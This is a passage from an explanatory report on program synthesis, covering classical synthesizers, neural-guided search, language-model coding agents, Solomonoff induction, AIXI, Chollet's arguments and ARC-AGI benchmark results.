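| Does eight of the ten Marcus-Brundage tasks | Partial evidence on games, code and proofs | Not shown |
| Passes all four parts of the Metaculus "general AI" question | No system accepted; one part is assembling a model car | Not met |

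## How does program synthesis work, and is a language model that writes code doing it?

A language model that writes a program in one go, with nothing checking the result, is doing program synthesis only in a loose sense. An agent that runs tests and revises its code comes much closer to the older meaning of the term, although passing tests doesn't prove that a program is correct. Formal mathematics fits the strict meaning best, because the Lean proofs of autumn 2026 are programs that a checker has accepted.

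In their 2017 survey, Gulwani and colleagues characterise a synthesizer by the specifications it accepts, the space of programs it considers and the technique it uses to search that space. Suppose the task is to write a program that finds the largest number in a list. The specification might require that the output is in the list and that no number in the list is greater. The space might contain every program of up to ten steps that uses a few basic list operations. The search proposes candidate programs, and a check rejects those that break the specification.

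A richer programming language can express more solutions, but it takes longer to search, and more of its programs will fit a given set of examples by accident. No algorithm can succeed every time when given a full programming language and an arbitrary specification.

### Programs from proofs

Some early researchers hoped to derive programs by logic. Manna and Waldinger (1978), in *A Deductive Approach to Program Synthesis*, treated the task as proving a theorem. One of their specifications is for whole-number square roots: given a whole number *n* that is at least 0, find a whole number *z* such that

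*z*² ≤ *n* < (*z* + 1)²

For *n* = 10 the answer is 3, since 9 ≤ 10 < 16. To get a program, one proves that a suitable *z* exists for every *n*. The proof must be constructive, meaning that it shows how to find *z*.

A simple constructive proof starts at zero and works upwards. For *n* = 0, *z* = 0 works. If *z* works for some *n*, then *z* + 1 works for *n* + 1 when (*z* + 1)² is at most *n* + 1, and otherwise *z* still works. You can get to any whole number this way, so a suitable *z* always exists.

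This proof contains a program that starts with *z* = 0, counts from 1 up to *n*, and adds 1 to *z* whenever (*z* + 1)² is no greater than the current count. The two cases in the proof become an "if", and the step from *n* to *n* + 1 becomes a loop. Manna and Waldinger's method builds the program in a table with columns for assumptions, goals and the piece of program built so far. When a goal reduces to "true", the last column holds the finished program. The proof also demonstrates that the program is correct, as *Deductive Synthesis Of The Unification Algorithm* (Manna and Waldinger, 1981) points out.

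The 1978 paper explains which deductions are valid but not which ones to try, and no implementation existed at the time. Finding a proof can take as much searching as finding a program. Somebody also has to write a complete logical specification, which Gulwani and colleagues say is often as hard as writing the program.

Such a specification is easy to get wrong. Manna and Waldinger specify sorting with two conditions: the output must be in order, and it must contain the same items as the input. If someone forgot the second condition, a program that always returned an empty list could be proved to meet the specification.

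### Programs from examples

Most people find it much easier to give an example than a logical formula. Gulwani studied Microsoft Excel help forums in *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (2011) and found that users usually described what they wanted by example. An expert would suggest a program, the user would find a row where it failed, and the exchange could take days. Gulwani built a tool to replace the expert, and Microsoft released it as FlashFill in Excel 2013.

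FlashFill writes programs in a domain-specific language, a small programming language made for one kind of problem. Its programs can print fixed text, copy part of the input, join pieces together, repeat a step and choose between cases. These operations are enough for many spreadsheet chores but very little else.

*Spreadsheet Data Manipulation Using Examples* (Gulwani, Harris and Singh, 2012) describes the task of reformatting a column of phone numbers. Suppose the user starts with one example, in which (425)-706-7709 becomes 425-706-7709.

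FlashFill begins by finding all the programs in its language that turn this input into this output. There are a huge number, because the 12-character output can be cut into consecutive pieces in 2,048 ways (2¹¹), and a program could produce each piece by several methods. But the output has only 78 stretches of consecutive characters (12 × 13 ÷ 2), so FlashFill works out how to produce each stretch once, then stores the programs as a network of shared parts.

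Now the user adds another example, in which 510.220.5586 should become 510-220-5586. FlashFill keeps only what fits both. Here is what happens to four ways of producing the middle piece:

| Method | Result for (425)-706-7709 | Result for 510.220.5586 |
|---|---|---|
| Print the fixed text "706" | 706 | 706, which is wrong |
| Copy the text between the first and last hyphens | 706 | None, as there are no hyphens |
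| Copy the second number | 706 | 220 |
| Copy the second-to-last run of letters or digits | 706 | 220 |

Two of the four methods remain, so FlashFill has to rank them. It ranks simpler and more general programs higher, and a good choice here is to join the first, second and third numbers with hyphens. The other method would wrongly copy "ext" from "510.220.5586 ext 9". To catch such cases, the tool can run all the remaining programs on the rest of the column and highlight any row where they disagree.

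The program still can't handle 745-8139, which has no third number. When the user types 425-745-8139 as the answer, FlashFill adds a condition to the program, which now joins the numbers if the input contains at least three and otherwise puts the area code 425 in front of the two. Gulwani reports that each round took less than a tenth of a second on average and one to four rounds were typically enough.

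Gulwani also reports that the prototype synthesized part of itself. But its language covers only text editing, so it can write only text-editing programs, and this result is not the beginning of a self-improving machine.

### The number of candidates

FlashFill is fast because its language is restricted. In a less restricted language, the number of candidate programs quickly becomes unmanageable. With 50 operations to choose from at each step, there are 50⁵ = 312.5 million chains of five operations. A computer that checked a million a second would check them all in about five minutes. There are about 10¹⁷ chains of ten, which would take the same computer about 3,000 years.

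Real programs are often much longer than ten steps. According to Gulwani and colleagues, a leading system of the time could explore a space of 10⁷⁹ programs, but rediscovering an expert's implementation of MD5, a standard function for computing digital fingerprints of files, would mean exploring a space of 10⁵⁹⁴³ programs.

A synthesizer can skip candidate programs that can't possibly work, such as one that gives a single number to an operation that sorts lists. Valkov, Chaudhari and colleagues (2018) used this kind of check in *HOUDINI*, a system that builds programs out of neural networks. They found that it greatly sped up the search, because only a small fraction of the programs of any given size have parts that fit together.

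A neural network can cut the search much further by predicting which operations are likely. If the right operation is always among its top 3 suggestions, the number of five-operation chains to search falls from 312.5 million to 3⁵ = 243. But if the right operation is in the top 3 only 90% of the time at each step, the remaining chains include the correct program about 59% of the time for chains of five (0.9⁵), and about 35% of the time for chains of ten.

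Using the network to decide what to try first is therefore safer than using it to rule anything out. *DeepCoder* (Balog, Gaunt and colleagues, 2016) did this with a language of 34 functions. One example program takes a list, keeps the negative numbers, multiplies them by 4, and sorts them in decreasing order. Given a list of twelve numbers, it returns −12, −20, −32, −36 and −68. Even without seeing the program, a person might notice that these numbers are all negative, divisible by 4 and in decreasing order.

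Balog and colleagues trained a network to recognize such clues by generating many programs and running them. The network estimates how likely each function is to appear in the unknown program. The search first tries programs made only from the most likely functions, and if none of these fits, it adds the next most likely function and starts again. A bad prediction therefore slows the search but doesn't put the answer out of reach. The network made the searches about ten times faster, and the method solved problems about as hard as the simplest ones on programming competition websites.

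Microsoft Research's *Neural-Guided Deductive Search* applied a similar idea to FlashFill-style tasks. At each branch of the search, a network predicted how well the best program in that branch would work on new inputs. This made the search 67% faster, and up to 12 times faster on some tasks, with no loss of accuracy.

### A language that grows

Guidance reduces the number of choices at each step. One can also reduce the number of steps, by giving the synthesizer more powerful operations. People did this by hand for FlashFill. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, built a system that does it automatically, by repeating a cycle of three phases:

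1. **Waking.** DreamCoder searches for programs that solve a set of practice tasks, using a neural network as a guide.
2. **Abstraction.** It looks for fragments that its solutions have in common, and adds the useful ones to its library as new operations.
3. **Dreaming.** It trains the network on the solutions it has found, and on random programs made from the library.

The abstraction phase favours whatever makes the library and all the solutions shortest in total. For example, a six-symbol fragment that appears in ten solutions is worth adding, because replacing it with a one-symbol name saves 50 symbols and defining the name takes only a few. If the fragment appears in just one solution, naming it saves nothing. Similar code can be hard to recognise, so DreamCoder also considers different ways to write each solution. In one case there were about 10¹⁴ of these, and representing them compactly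 allowed it to discover "map", a basic operation that applies a function to every item in a list.

Ellis and colleagues estimate the difficulty of a search as roughly the number of likely choices at each step, raised to the power of the program's length. A larger library adds choices but shortens the programs, which usually makes the search much easier. Suppose DreamCoder adds ten useful two-step combinations to the 50 operations above. If the program it needs is a chain of five of these combinations, it has 60⁵, or about 780 million, candidates to consider instead of 10¹⁷.

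The effect was even larger on a real task, sorting a list. After six cycles, DreamCoder took under ten minutes to find a program that takes the largest number, then the second largest, and so on. The program makes five calls to library functions. Written in the original operations, it has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues calculate that finding it by brute force would have taken more than 10⁷² years.

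DreamCoder gets better at learning with practice and usually needs only a few examples of a new function, so it is closer to Chollet's idea of intelligence than FlashFill is. But people still chose its starting operations and practice tasks, which included 109 exercises on lists. They also designed its network to suit the subject, for example using an image-processing network for drawing tasks.

### Language models as synthesizers

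A language model doesn't need a special language for each subject, because it can answer in any programming language that was common in its training data. Codex, an early and influential example that OpenAI introduced in 2021, was a language model further trained on publicly available code.

Like other language models, Codex produced its answer one token at a time, picking from those its network rated as likely. In DeepCoder's terms, this is a guide without a search, because the model follows one path through an enormous space of programs and nothing tests the result. More recent models work through a problem in text before they answer, and may consider and reject several ideas. This is a kind of search, but the model can still misjudge what code would do unless something runs it.

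One remedy is to ask for many programs. Researchers measure the benefit with pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* samples is correct, where "correct" means that it passes a set of tests. If *n* samples include *c* correct ones, the usual estimate is

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, so the fraction is the share of groups of *k* samples that contain no correct program. For example, if 2 out of 10 samples are correct, 56 of the 252 possible groups of 5 contain neither correct program, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

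If we treat the observed 20% as the model's exact success rate, the chance that at least one of five samples is correct is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. On average, this method gives an estimate that is too low.

A high pass@5 helps only someone who can tell which of the five programs works. A user who has no tests and picks one of those ten samples at random will get a correct program 20% of the time.

DeepMind's AlphaCode, from 2022, attempted programming contest problems, each with a description in English and a few example inputs and outputs. According to the computer scientist Aaronson in *AlphaCode as a dog speaking mediocre English*, it sampled about a million candidate programs per problem, discarded most of them because they failed the examples, and then had to choose among the thousands that were left. It solved about a third of the problems, which made it comparable to a mediocre human contestant.

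One problem that impressed Aaronson was a convoluted story about singers. AlphaCode had to extract a system of equations from the story and find a quick way to solve it. FlashFill and DreamCoder could not have taken the written problem as input.

A colleague of Aaronson's suggested that the number of samples needed might grow exponentially with the length of the program. If a model has an independent 50% chance of getting each line right, it will need about a million samples on average to get a correct 20-line program (2²⁰), and about a trillion for 40 lines. If its chance is 99% per line, 82% of its 20-line programs and 67% of its 40-line programs will be correct on the first attempt. Better models can therefore write much longer programs before the number of samples becomes impractical, but even at 99% per line, a model would get a thousand-line program right only about once in 23,000 attempts.

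### Revising instead of starting again

AlphaCode discarded a failed program even if 19 of its 20 lines were right. Today's coding agents usually keep the program and try to fix it. They use a refinement loop, in which a system proposes a solution, gets feedback and revises it. For example, an agent might write a function that averages a list by dividing the sum by the number of items. A test with an empty list produces a division-by-zero error. The agent reads the error message, adds a line to handle empty lists and runs all the tests again, in case the change has broken something else.

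Program synthesis used a stricter version of this loop long before coding agents existed. Gulwani and colleagues describe counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, in which one component proposes programs and a checker looks for inputs on which they fail. If the task is to find the largest number in a list, the first proposal might be to return the first item. The checker finds a counterexample, the list (1, 2), for which the answer should be 2. Returning the last item works for that list but fails on (2, 1), and returning the larger of the first and last items fails on (1, 3, 2). Each new proposal has to handle all the earlier counterexamples.

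If the checker can prove that no counterexample exists, the program is correct for every possible input, whereas a coding agent's tests cover only the inputs somebody thought of.

### Is this program synthesis?

Gulwani and colleagues define program synthesis broadly enough to include language models, since they allow specifications in ordinary language and count statistical methods as a way to search. They also say synthesizers typically search for a program that is consistent with the specification. One unchecked sample from a language model doesn't fit this description well, because the model doesn't search through alternative programs and there is no guarantee that the result does what the user asked for. AlphaCode fits it better, because it proposed programs and rejected those that failed the examples. An agent with tests also searches for programs and checks them, and it uses the feedback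 to guide its search.

If a user supplies tests and an agent returns only code that passes them, the user gets the same kind of guarantee that FlashFill gives. FlashFill guarantees that a program fits the user's examples, but the program may still not do what the user meant. Code that passes its tests may also be wrong. Hardly anybody would deny that FlashFill does program synthesis, so this weakness is not a reason to deny that the agent does it too.

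People don't usually meet the stricter standard either. One reader of Aaronson's post wrote that he would want a mathematical justification before letting one of AlphaCode's programs control his pacemaker. Aaronson replied that he had never formally verified any of his own programs.

Classical synthesizers and language model agents still differ when a search fails. A classical synthesizer that has searched its whole space of programs can report that no program in its language fits the specification. If an agent stops after fifty failed attempts, the task may be impossible, or another attempt might have worked.

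### Why a wrong program can pass its tests

One of the help-forum exchanges that Gulwani studied shows how easily this happens. A user wanted to extract phone numbers such as 865-000-0000 from messy lines of text in a spreadsheet. In her first examples the number came straight after a square bracket, so an expert wrote a program that copied the 12 characters after the bracket. It worked on those examples but failed on a line with no bracket. The expert's next program found the first hyphen and copied the characters around it. It failed on a line containing the name GEDA-MARY, from which it would have extracted "EDA-MARY 100". The third program looked for the pattern of a phone number and worked on the whole spreadsheet.

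Testing every input is rarely possible. A function that takes two 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take almost 600 years. Random tests are good at finding common faults, but a thousand of them have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a fault that affects one input in a million.

The tests can also be wrong in the same way as the program. Suppose an agent writes a function that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year. The function will pass any test that uses a year from 1901 to 2099, but fail for 2100, which is not a leap year. If the agent also writes the tests and makes the same mistake, it might add one that expects 2100 to be a leap year. The function would then pass every test, and a correct function would fail. Faulty tests cause similar problems in coding benchmarks.

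Gulwani and colleagues describe a "distinguishing input", an input for which two programs that fit all the examples so far give different outputs. For the simple leap-year rule and the full one, 2100 is such an input. A synthesizer that finds one can show it to the user, who picks the correct output. This is much less work for the user than reading the code, but someone has to know the answer.

### Proofs as programs

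In Lean, a program that passes the check is correct, at least for whatever the specification states. Manna and Waldinger extracted programs from proofs, but in Lean a proof already is a program. For example, a proof that "A and B" implies "B and A" is a function that takes a pair, a proof of A and a proof of B, and returns it in the opposite order. The theorem specifies the kinds of input and output, and Lean's kernel checks that the function fits them for all inputs, without having to run it on any.

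A system that finds Lean proofs is therefore doing program synthesis in the strict sense, because it has a formal specification, a space of possible programs and a complete check.

Most such programs aren't useful as software. Lean proofs can use an axiom which asserts that something exists without giving a way to compute it, so many of them can't produce an answer when run. People can also use Lean to prove that ordinary software is correct, for instance that a sorting function always returns the same items in sorted order. But somebody then has to write the specification, which is the same problem deductive synthesis has. Two conditions are enough to specify sorting, though nobody knows how to write down the conditions for a good web page.

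## Could searching for programs be what general intelligence consists of?

Someone learning how the world works has only observations, not a specification. The boldest claim about program synthesis is that general intelligence consists of finding programs that explain such observations. In theory, a learner with unlimited computing power could do extremely well this way. It is much less clear that a real machine should search for programs explicitly, because ordinary neural network training may already find something like them.

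### The ideal learner

The theoretical case starts from the physical Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a computer with enough time and memory could simulate any physical process to any desired accuracy. If the thesis is true, some program could generate what a learner observes, such as the positions of a planet on successive nights.

The next premise is that learning means inferring such a program from the observations. But infinitely many programs fit any finite set of observations, so the learner uses Occam's razor, as in Legg and Hutter's measure, and treats shorter programs as more likely to be right.

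In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff turned these premises into an exact rule for prediction, Solomonoff induction. The learner considers every program whose output begins with the data so far and gives a program of *n* bits a weight of 2^(−*n*). The probability of each possible next digit is the share of the total weight that belongs to programs that output it next. Suppose, for simplicity, that only two programs fit the data 0101010101. A 10-bit program repeats "01" forever, so its next digit is 0. A 15-bit program prints "01" five times and then only 1s, so its next digit is 1. The shorter program has 32 times the weight, so the learner gives 0 a probability of about 97% (32/33). If the next digit turns out to be 1, the learner discards the shorter program.

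*Deep learning as program synthesis*, a 2026 essay about neural networks, points out that some supposed proofs that this is the best way to learn are circular, because they assume that short programs produce the data and conclude that a learner should prefer short programs. A better proof assumes nothing about where the data come from. If a 1,000-bit program can carry out a rival method of prediction, Solomonoff's mixture includes that method with a weight of about 2^(−1000), so it gives every sequence at least about 2^(−1000) times the probability that the rival gives it. Measured in bits (the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened), the mixture's total error is therefore at most about 1,000 bits more than the rival's. Over a million observations, the difference averages at most about a thousandth of a bit per observation.

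This is a remarkable guarantee, but no computer can deliver it, because of the same never-ending programs that make Kolmogorov complexity uncomputable.

### Finding a solution and choosing an action

Leonid Levin's 1973 search method can actually run. It applies to problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as factoring a number. Levin search runs all possible programs side by side and gives each *n*-bit program a share of the computing time proportional to 2^(−*n*). If a program of length *l* solves the problem in *t* steps, the search takes at most about 2^*l* × *t* steps.

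For a 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps, this comes to about a billion steps, or one second on a computer that does a billion steps a second. A 100-bit program is only about a dozen characters of ordinary code, but if it also needs 1,000 steps, the same computer would take about 40 million billion years.

Theorists nevertheless call Levin search optimal, because the factor 2^*l* depends only on the program and not on the size of the problem. If the fastest factoring program were 1,000 bits long, Levin search would be slower than that program by a factor of about 10³⁰¹, for large and small numbers alike. Theorists usually ignore constant factors, but one this large would make the search impractical.

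Marcus Hutter's AIXI extends Solomonoff induction from prediction to choosing actions. At each step it considers every program that could describe its environment and fits its experience so far, again giving shorter programs more weight. It then works out which course of action would bring the most reward on average and takes the first action in it. AIXI gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure, which uses the same weights. Like Solomonoff induction, it is uncomputable.

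The choice of reference machine, which decides how long each program is, matters more for AIXI than for a predictor. A predictor that starts with bad weights keeps getting data that correct them, while an agent might never take the action that would reveal its mistake. Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that with an unlucky choice of machine, AIXI could expect disaster if it ever departed from some fixed routine, so it would stick to the routine and never find out that it was wrong.

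These results suggest that searching over programs would be enough for something like general intelligence if computing power were unlimited. They don't show that intelligence requires such a search, or that a machine with limited resources should try to approximate one. Similarly, a chess player could in principle play perfectly by examining every possible continuation to the end of the game, but no strong player, human or machine, does this.

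*SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026) draws the stronger conclusion that AI can progress further only in combination with symbolic methods, which work with explicit rules. It bases this on a claimed proof that the power to predict depends on compressing data into the program that generated them, rather than on finding statistical regularities. Even if the theorem holds, it doesn't rule out a neural network learning the right program.

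The experiments by Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues don't settle the matter either. In one, forecasting models had to predict the last digit of binary sequences that follow a simple recursive rule. The best model was right 70% of the time, while two others barely reached 50%, no better than guessing. The researchers compared these models with their own method, which estimates complexity by running a huge number of small programs. They had also used this method to pick out the simple sequences, which gave it an obvious advantage.

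### Using intuition to guide the search

François Chollet makes a more practical case for program search. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Francois Chollet* (2024), he argued that no amount of training can prepare a system for everything, because the world keeps changing. Many insects get by on innate behaviour, and evolution could have equipped us the same way if our environment had been predictable enough. Instead, we can handle situations that neither we nor our ancestors have met, and Chollet thinks this requires building a new program on the spot from pieces we already know.

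Chollet thinks neural networks and program search have opposite weaknesses. A network is a smooth curve, so gradient descent, the usual training method, can find good weights quickly by calculating at every step which small changes would help. But training takes a great many examples, and Chollet holds that the network then works well only on inputs similar to them. A discrete program can capture an exact rule from one or two examples, but finding it may require trying an enormous number of candidates. For instance, a network trained on millions of short sums may get a very long one wrong, while the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying works for numbers of any length.

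*How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024) connects this contrast to two kinds of abstraction. One compares things by how similar they are and merges them into a typical case, which is roughly how people recognise a chair they have never seen. The other compares the structure of programs and looks for exact matches. Suppose one program totals the prices in a shopping basket and another totals a team's goals over a season. Both start at zero and add each item in turn, so a programmer can replace them with a single "sum" function.

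Chollet proposes making program search manageable with the kind of abstraction that neural networks are good at. He compares this to chess, where players calculate a few promising moves in detail and use intuition to ignore the rest. His other example is the Paris metro. A route runs through separate stations, but a passenger with a map can see roughly which way to go without considering every line. A neural network could likewise learn a "map" of programs, so that the search starts near the likely answer. Other networks could turn raw input into objects for the programs to work on, and judge whether a half-finished program is worth continuing. DeepCoder used a network to guide search in this way, although only for short programs that process lists.

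Some of Chollet's evidence is now out of date. In 2024 he claimed that language models mostly retrieve memorised programs and fail at the slightest novelty. One of his examples was the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. He said models could decode it only for the shifts that often appear online. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 are hard to explain as mere retrieval, since nobody had written them before.

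Patel told Chollet that some people expected language models to reach AGI within a few years. They thought developers could add deliberate reasoning fairly easily by using reinforcement learning to reward chains of thought that led to correct answers. Chollet replied that this was "the very hard and unobvious part", but agreed that the question was empirical. Developers have since had much more success with this approach than he expected. He also said he would change his mind about language models if he saw a large number of cases in which they adapted on the fly to tasks that were truly new to them.

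### Ndea

In January 2025, after leaving Google, Chollet founded a laboratory called Ndea with Mike Knoop to pursue his approach. The name combines the Greek words *ennoia* (intuitive understanding) and *dianoia* (logical thinking), according to The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI*. The founders thought program synthesis was about where deep learning had been in 2012, at the start of its rapid rise. They wanted to build an AI that learns at least as efficiently as people and keeps improving, and to use it to speed up science, and Chollet gave them "a small but real chance" of succeeding.

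Ndea doesn't seem to have published anything like such a machine yet. One of its researchers, Clément Bonnet, co-wrote *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane et al., 2026), which addresses a narrower problem, the labour of designing a domain-specific language for each new subject. The system in the paper learns its own language instead. One part of the system guesses a program from the examples, and a neural network runs it. Small changes to the program change the output smoothly, so gradient descent can improve the guess. Macfarlane and colleagues report that this worked better than several other neural methods on tasks that required combining familiar parts in new ways. The system isn't quite what Chollet described to Patel, because it searches by gradient descent.

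Envisioning's glossary entry *symbolic descent* credits Chollet's laboratory with a more radical idea. Symbolic descent would search for the shortest program that captures the structure of the data, instead of fitting a network's weights. This is close to Solomonoff's ideal, so it has the same problem of too many candidate programs. Ordinary gradient descent can't help, because it relies on small adjustments and symbols can't be changed by small amounts.

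GPT-6 Astra has begun to write something like programs by itself. ARC Prize found that when Astra played the ARC-AGI-3 games, it kept notes in a shorthand it had invented for them. The notes recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make in what order. In a separate setup where it could also run code, Astra wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for the guards' patrols, and one to check its predictions against what had happened.

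Chollet doesn't seem to have said publicly what Astra means for his argument, though he and Knoop reviewed ARC Prize's analysis before publication. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Gary Marcus (2026) was delighted by the notes because he had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world. He also warned that nobody knows how robust the ability is and that OpenAI has revealed little about how the system works.

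Astra's notes suggest that symbolic rules help with unfamiliar problems, as Chollet and Marcus have long said. But the notes are also evidence that engineers don't have to build a separate program search to get such rules, unless OpenAI has built one without disclosing it.

### Does training already find programs?

*Deep learning as program synthesis* proposes that a neural network could come to do this because training is itself a practical way to find simple programs that explain the data. A "program" here means a solution built by combining small steps, each using only a few inputs. On this hypothesis, gradient descent reaches a result similar to that of listing candidate programs and rejecting them one by one, although it never does this.

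Some of the clearest evidence comes from a network that learned to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 60 + 70 is 17 because the sum passes 113 and starts again. The network trained on about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised those but did no better than chance on the others. Much later, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly perfect within a few thousand training steps. Researchers call this delayed success "grokking".

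The network's weights show what had changed. During the memorising phase they had little structure, but later they placed the numbers around a circle, so that adding two numbers meant adding two angles. To score a possible answer *c* to *a* + *b*, the network in effect adds up terms of the form

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

for a few whole numbers *k*. If *c* is correct, every cosine equals 1. If it is wrong, the cosines differ and largely cancel. Researchers confirmed this account by disabling parts of the network and observing the effect. Nobody had shown the network any trigonometry, only sums and their answers.

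Similar structure appears in larger networks. Chris Olah and colleagues traced how the later layers of InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, use the earlier ones. A unit that responds to dogs' heads gets its input from units that respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. The network also uses the same edge detectors for wheels, faces and buildings, much as a program calls one function from many places.

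A 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues also provides indirect evidence. They trained the same kind of network on photographs with correct labels and on photographs with random ones. It fitted both sets almost perfectly, but only the network trained on correct labels did well on new photographs. We would expect this result if training favours simple programs, because correct labels follow rules, while random ones can only be memorised. But the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations of why networks generalise.

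Chollet accepts some of this. When Patel raised grokking, he called it "memorization plus regularization", where regularization is anything that pushes the network toward a simpler solution, such as the penalty on large weights in the clock example. He agreed that this leads to generalisation, and that language models store reusable pieces of programs because they have limited space. But he objects that they can generalise only locally. The clock network, for example, would need more training to handle a clock of 114 hours. It learned its program during training, whereas a solver facing a new puzzle has to find one after training has ended. His objection applies less clearly to today's reasoning models, because they can try out and reject ideas in text while working on a problem.

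Much of the hypothesis is still conjecture. The essay acknowledges that results as clean as the clock and the dog detector are very rare, and that the same methods explain only a small part of a language model. It compares the researchers to neuroscientists who study a games console's processor by measuring its transistors, and who would see a mess even though the processor is running a program. The comparison is a fair warning against giving up too early, but a network with no program in it would presumably look like a mess too.

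No one knows how to say exactly which program a set of weights contains. One can change the weights smoothly from those of one program to those of another, with no obvious point where the first becomes the second. It is also unclear how gradient descent, which only follows the slope around the current weights, could find simple programs quickly when explicit versions of Solomonoff's search take exponential time.

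Gradient descent can't find every short program. Cryptographers use short programs whose output looks random to anybody without the key. If gradient descent could learn these quickly from examples, it would break the encryption. A reader of the essay described a more ordinary failure. A network had to answer a yes-or-no question about each of several images and report whether the number of yeses was odd. It stopped learning at about four images, but could handle up to 20 when the training also included the answer for each image. The program for this task is short, but a mostly correct version does no better than guessing, so gradient descent gets almost no signal for improving it.

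If the hypothesis is right, general intelligence may well consist of finding programs, but engineers wouldn't need to build a separate search for them.

### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that general methods that take advantage of more computing eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem. He called this "the bitter lesson" of AI's history. In image recognition, for example, researchers spent years deciding by hand which features a program should look for, but networks that learned their own features then did better. This seems to count against Chollet's plan, in which people design the overall structure and may also supply the basic operations.

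But searching for programs is also a general method that can use more computing, and Sutton named search and learning as the methods that scale. His lesson counts more against hand-made domain-specific languages, which contain a lot of human knowledge, but program search doesn't need one. DreamCoder extended its own language, the system from Macfarlane and colleagues learns one, and a language model can write Python.

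This defence is much weaker for brute-force search, which gains much less from cheaper computing than search guided by a network. Knoop and Chollet estimate that computing becomes 100 times cheaper every decade. If each step has 50 possible operations, testing 100 times as many candidates extends the search to programs only about 1.2 steps longer. If a network narrows each choice to three operations, the same increase allows about 4.2 extra steps.

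Hand-written rules can guide the search instead of a neural network. Case and Danger (2026), in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used such rules to guide a search for programs that compress ARC puzzles, and solved some of the puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. They got better results by adding a neural system, and don't recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

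As the guide improves, Chollet's design also becomes harder to distinguish from a neural network that simply proposes an answer, because little search is needed if the network's first suggestion is nearly always right. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a similar outcome, although the search there was for finished grids rather than programs. The company's researchers wanted to train a network to guide an evolutionary search. The guidance disappointed them, but the small model they had built to supply candidate answers solved most of the puzzles.

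## What have the ARC-AGI results shown about program search?

Chollet designed ARC-AGI expecting that machines would need some form of program search to solve it, so the results are a fair test of his idea, and they partly support it. While language models were weak, searching for programs greatly increased how many puzzles a given model could solve. But general models later reached the highest scores without a search built for the puzzles. Some of these models write programs, or something close to programs, as they work, and it is unclear how much of their success depends on that.

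ARC-AGI scores are comparable only if they come from the same version of the benchmark and the same set of puzzles. ARC-AGI-2 has three evaluation sets of 120 puzzles each, according to eWeek. Scores on the public set are the weakest evidence, because anyone can study those puzzles and developers can tune a system to them without meaning to. ARC Prize uses the semi-private set to test commercial models over the internet, so those puzzles could leak. The private set is for contests on the website Kaggle, where entries run offline with limited computing power.

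### From hand-written operations to Python

Johan Sokrates Wind won the first contest, in 2020, without a neural network. He wrote about 140 operations on grids, such as cropping and recolouring, and his program searched for short chains of them that reproduced the examples. It solved 20% of the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. All of that year's entries combined could have solved 49%, which suggests that about half the puzzles were simple enough to solve by brute force.

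In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research replaced the hand-written operations with Python and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write the programs. GPT-4o proposed about 5,000 programs for each puzzle. Greenblatt's software ran them on the examples, showed GPT-4o the errors in the most promising ones, and collected about 3,000 revisions. The system solved 50% of a sample of public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, while GPT-4o solved fewer than 10% when asked for the answer directly.

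Each doubling of the number of programs raised the score by about 3 percentage points. At that rate, going from 50% to 80% would have taken ten more doublings, or about 8 million programs per puzzle. Guiding the search better was clearly more promising than making it longer.

### Training on the puzzle itself

The leading contest entries of 2024 used test-time training, in which a network continues to learn after it receives the puzzle. A typical system makes many variants of the examples by rotating the grids and swapping the colours, trains briefly on these, and produces the answer grid directly. *ARC-AGI-2* reports that the team MindsAI reached 55.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles this way. The ARChitects, who scored 53.5%, won the prize because MindsAI didn't publish its code.

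The systems wrote no programs, but their scores were slightly higher than Greenblatt's and came from puzzles that nobody could study in advance. Program search is still useful, because the two methods have different strengths. *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* compared them by training two kinds of model with the same architecture on the same problems, one to write a Python program for each puzzle and the other to predict the answer grid. Each kind mostly solved puzzles that the other did not. Writing programs worked better for exact computation, such as counting, and direct prediction worked better when the rule depended on a looser visual impression.

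The comparison also shows that programs are hard to exclude entirely. Both kinds of model trained on puzzles generated by Python programs that a language model had written, so even the models that only predicted grids learned to imitate the output of code.

In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. ARC Prize first estimated that the lower-compute run cost roughly $20 a puzzle, and later raised the estimate to about $200. o3 was a general language model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, although its training data included many of the public ARC training puzzles. Chollet speculated that o3 searched through chains of thought, each acting as a program in ordinary language, but OpenAI never published enough detail to check this.

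### Evolving programs with a language model

The second version of the benchmark left out puzzles that brute force could solve, and the language models of early 2025 scored very poorly on it. eWeek's launch figures include 1.3% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and zero for Anthropic's Claude 3.7.

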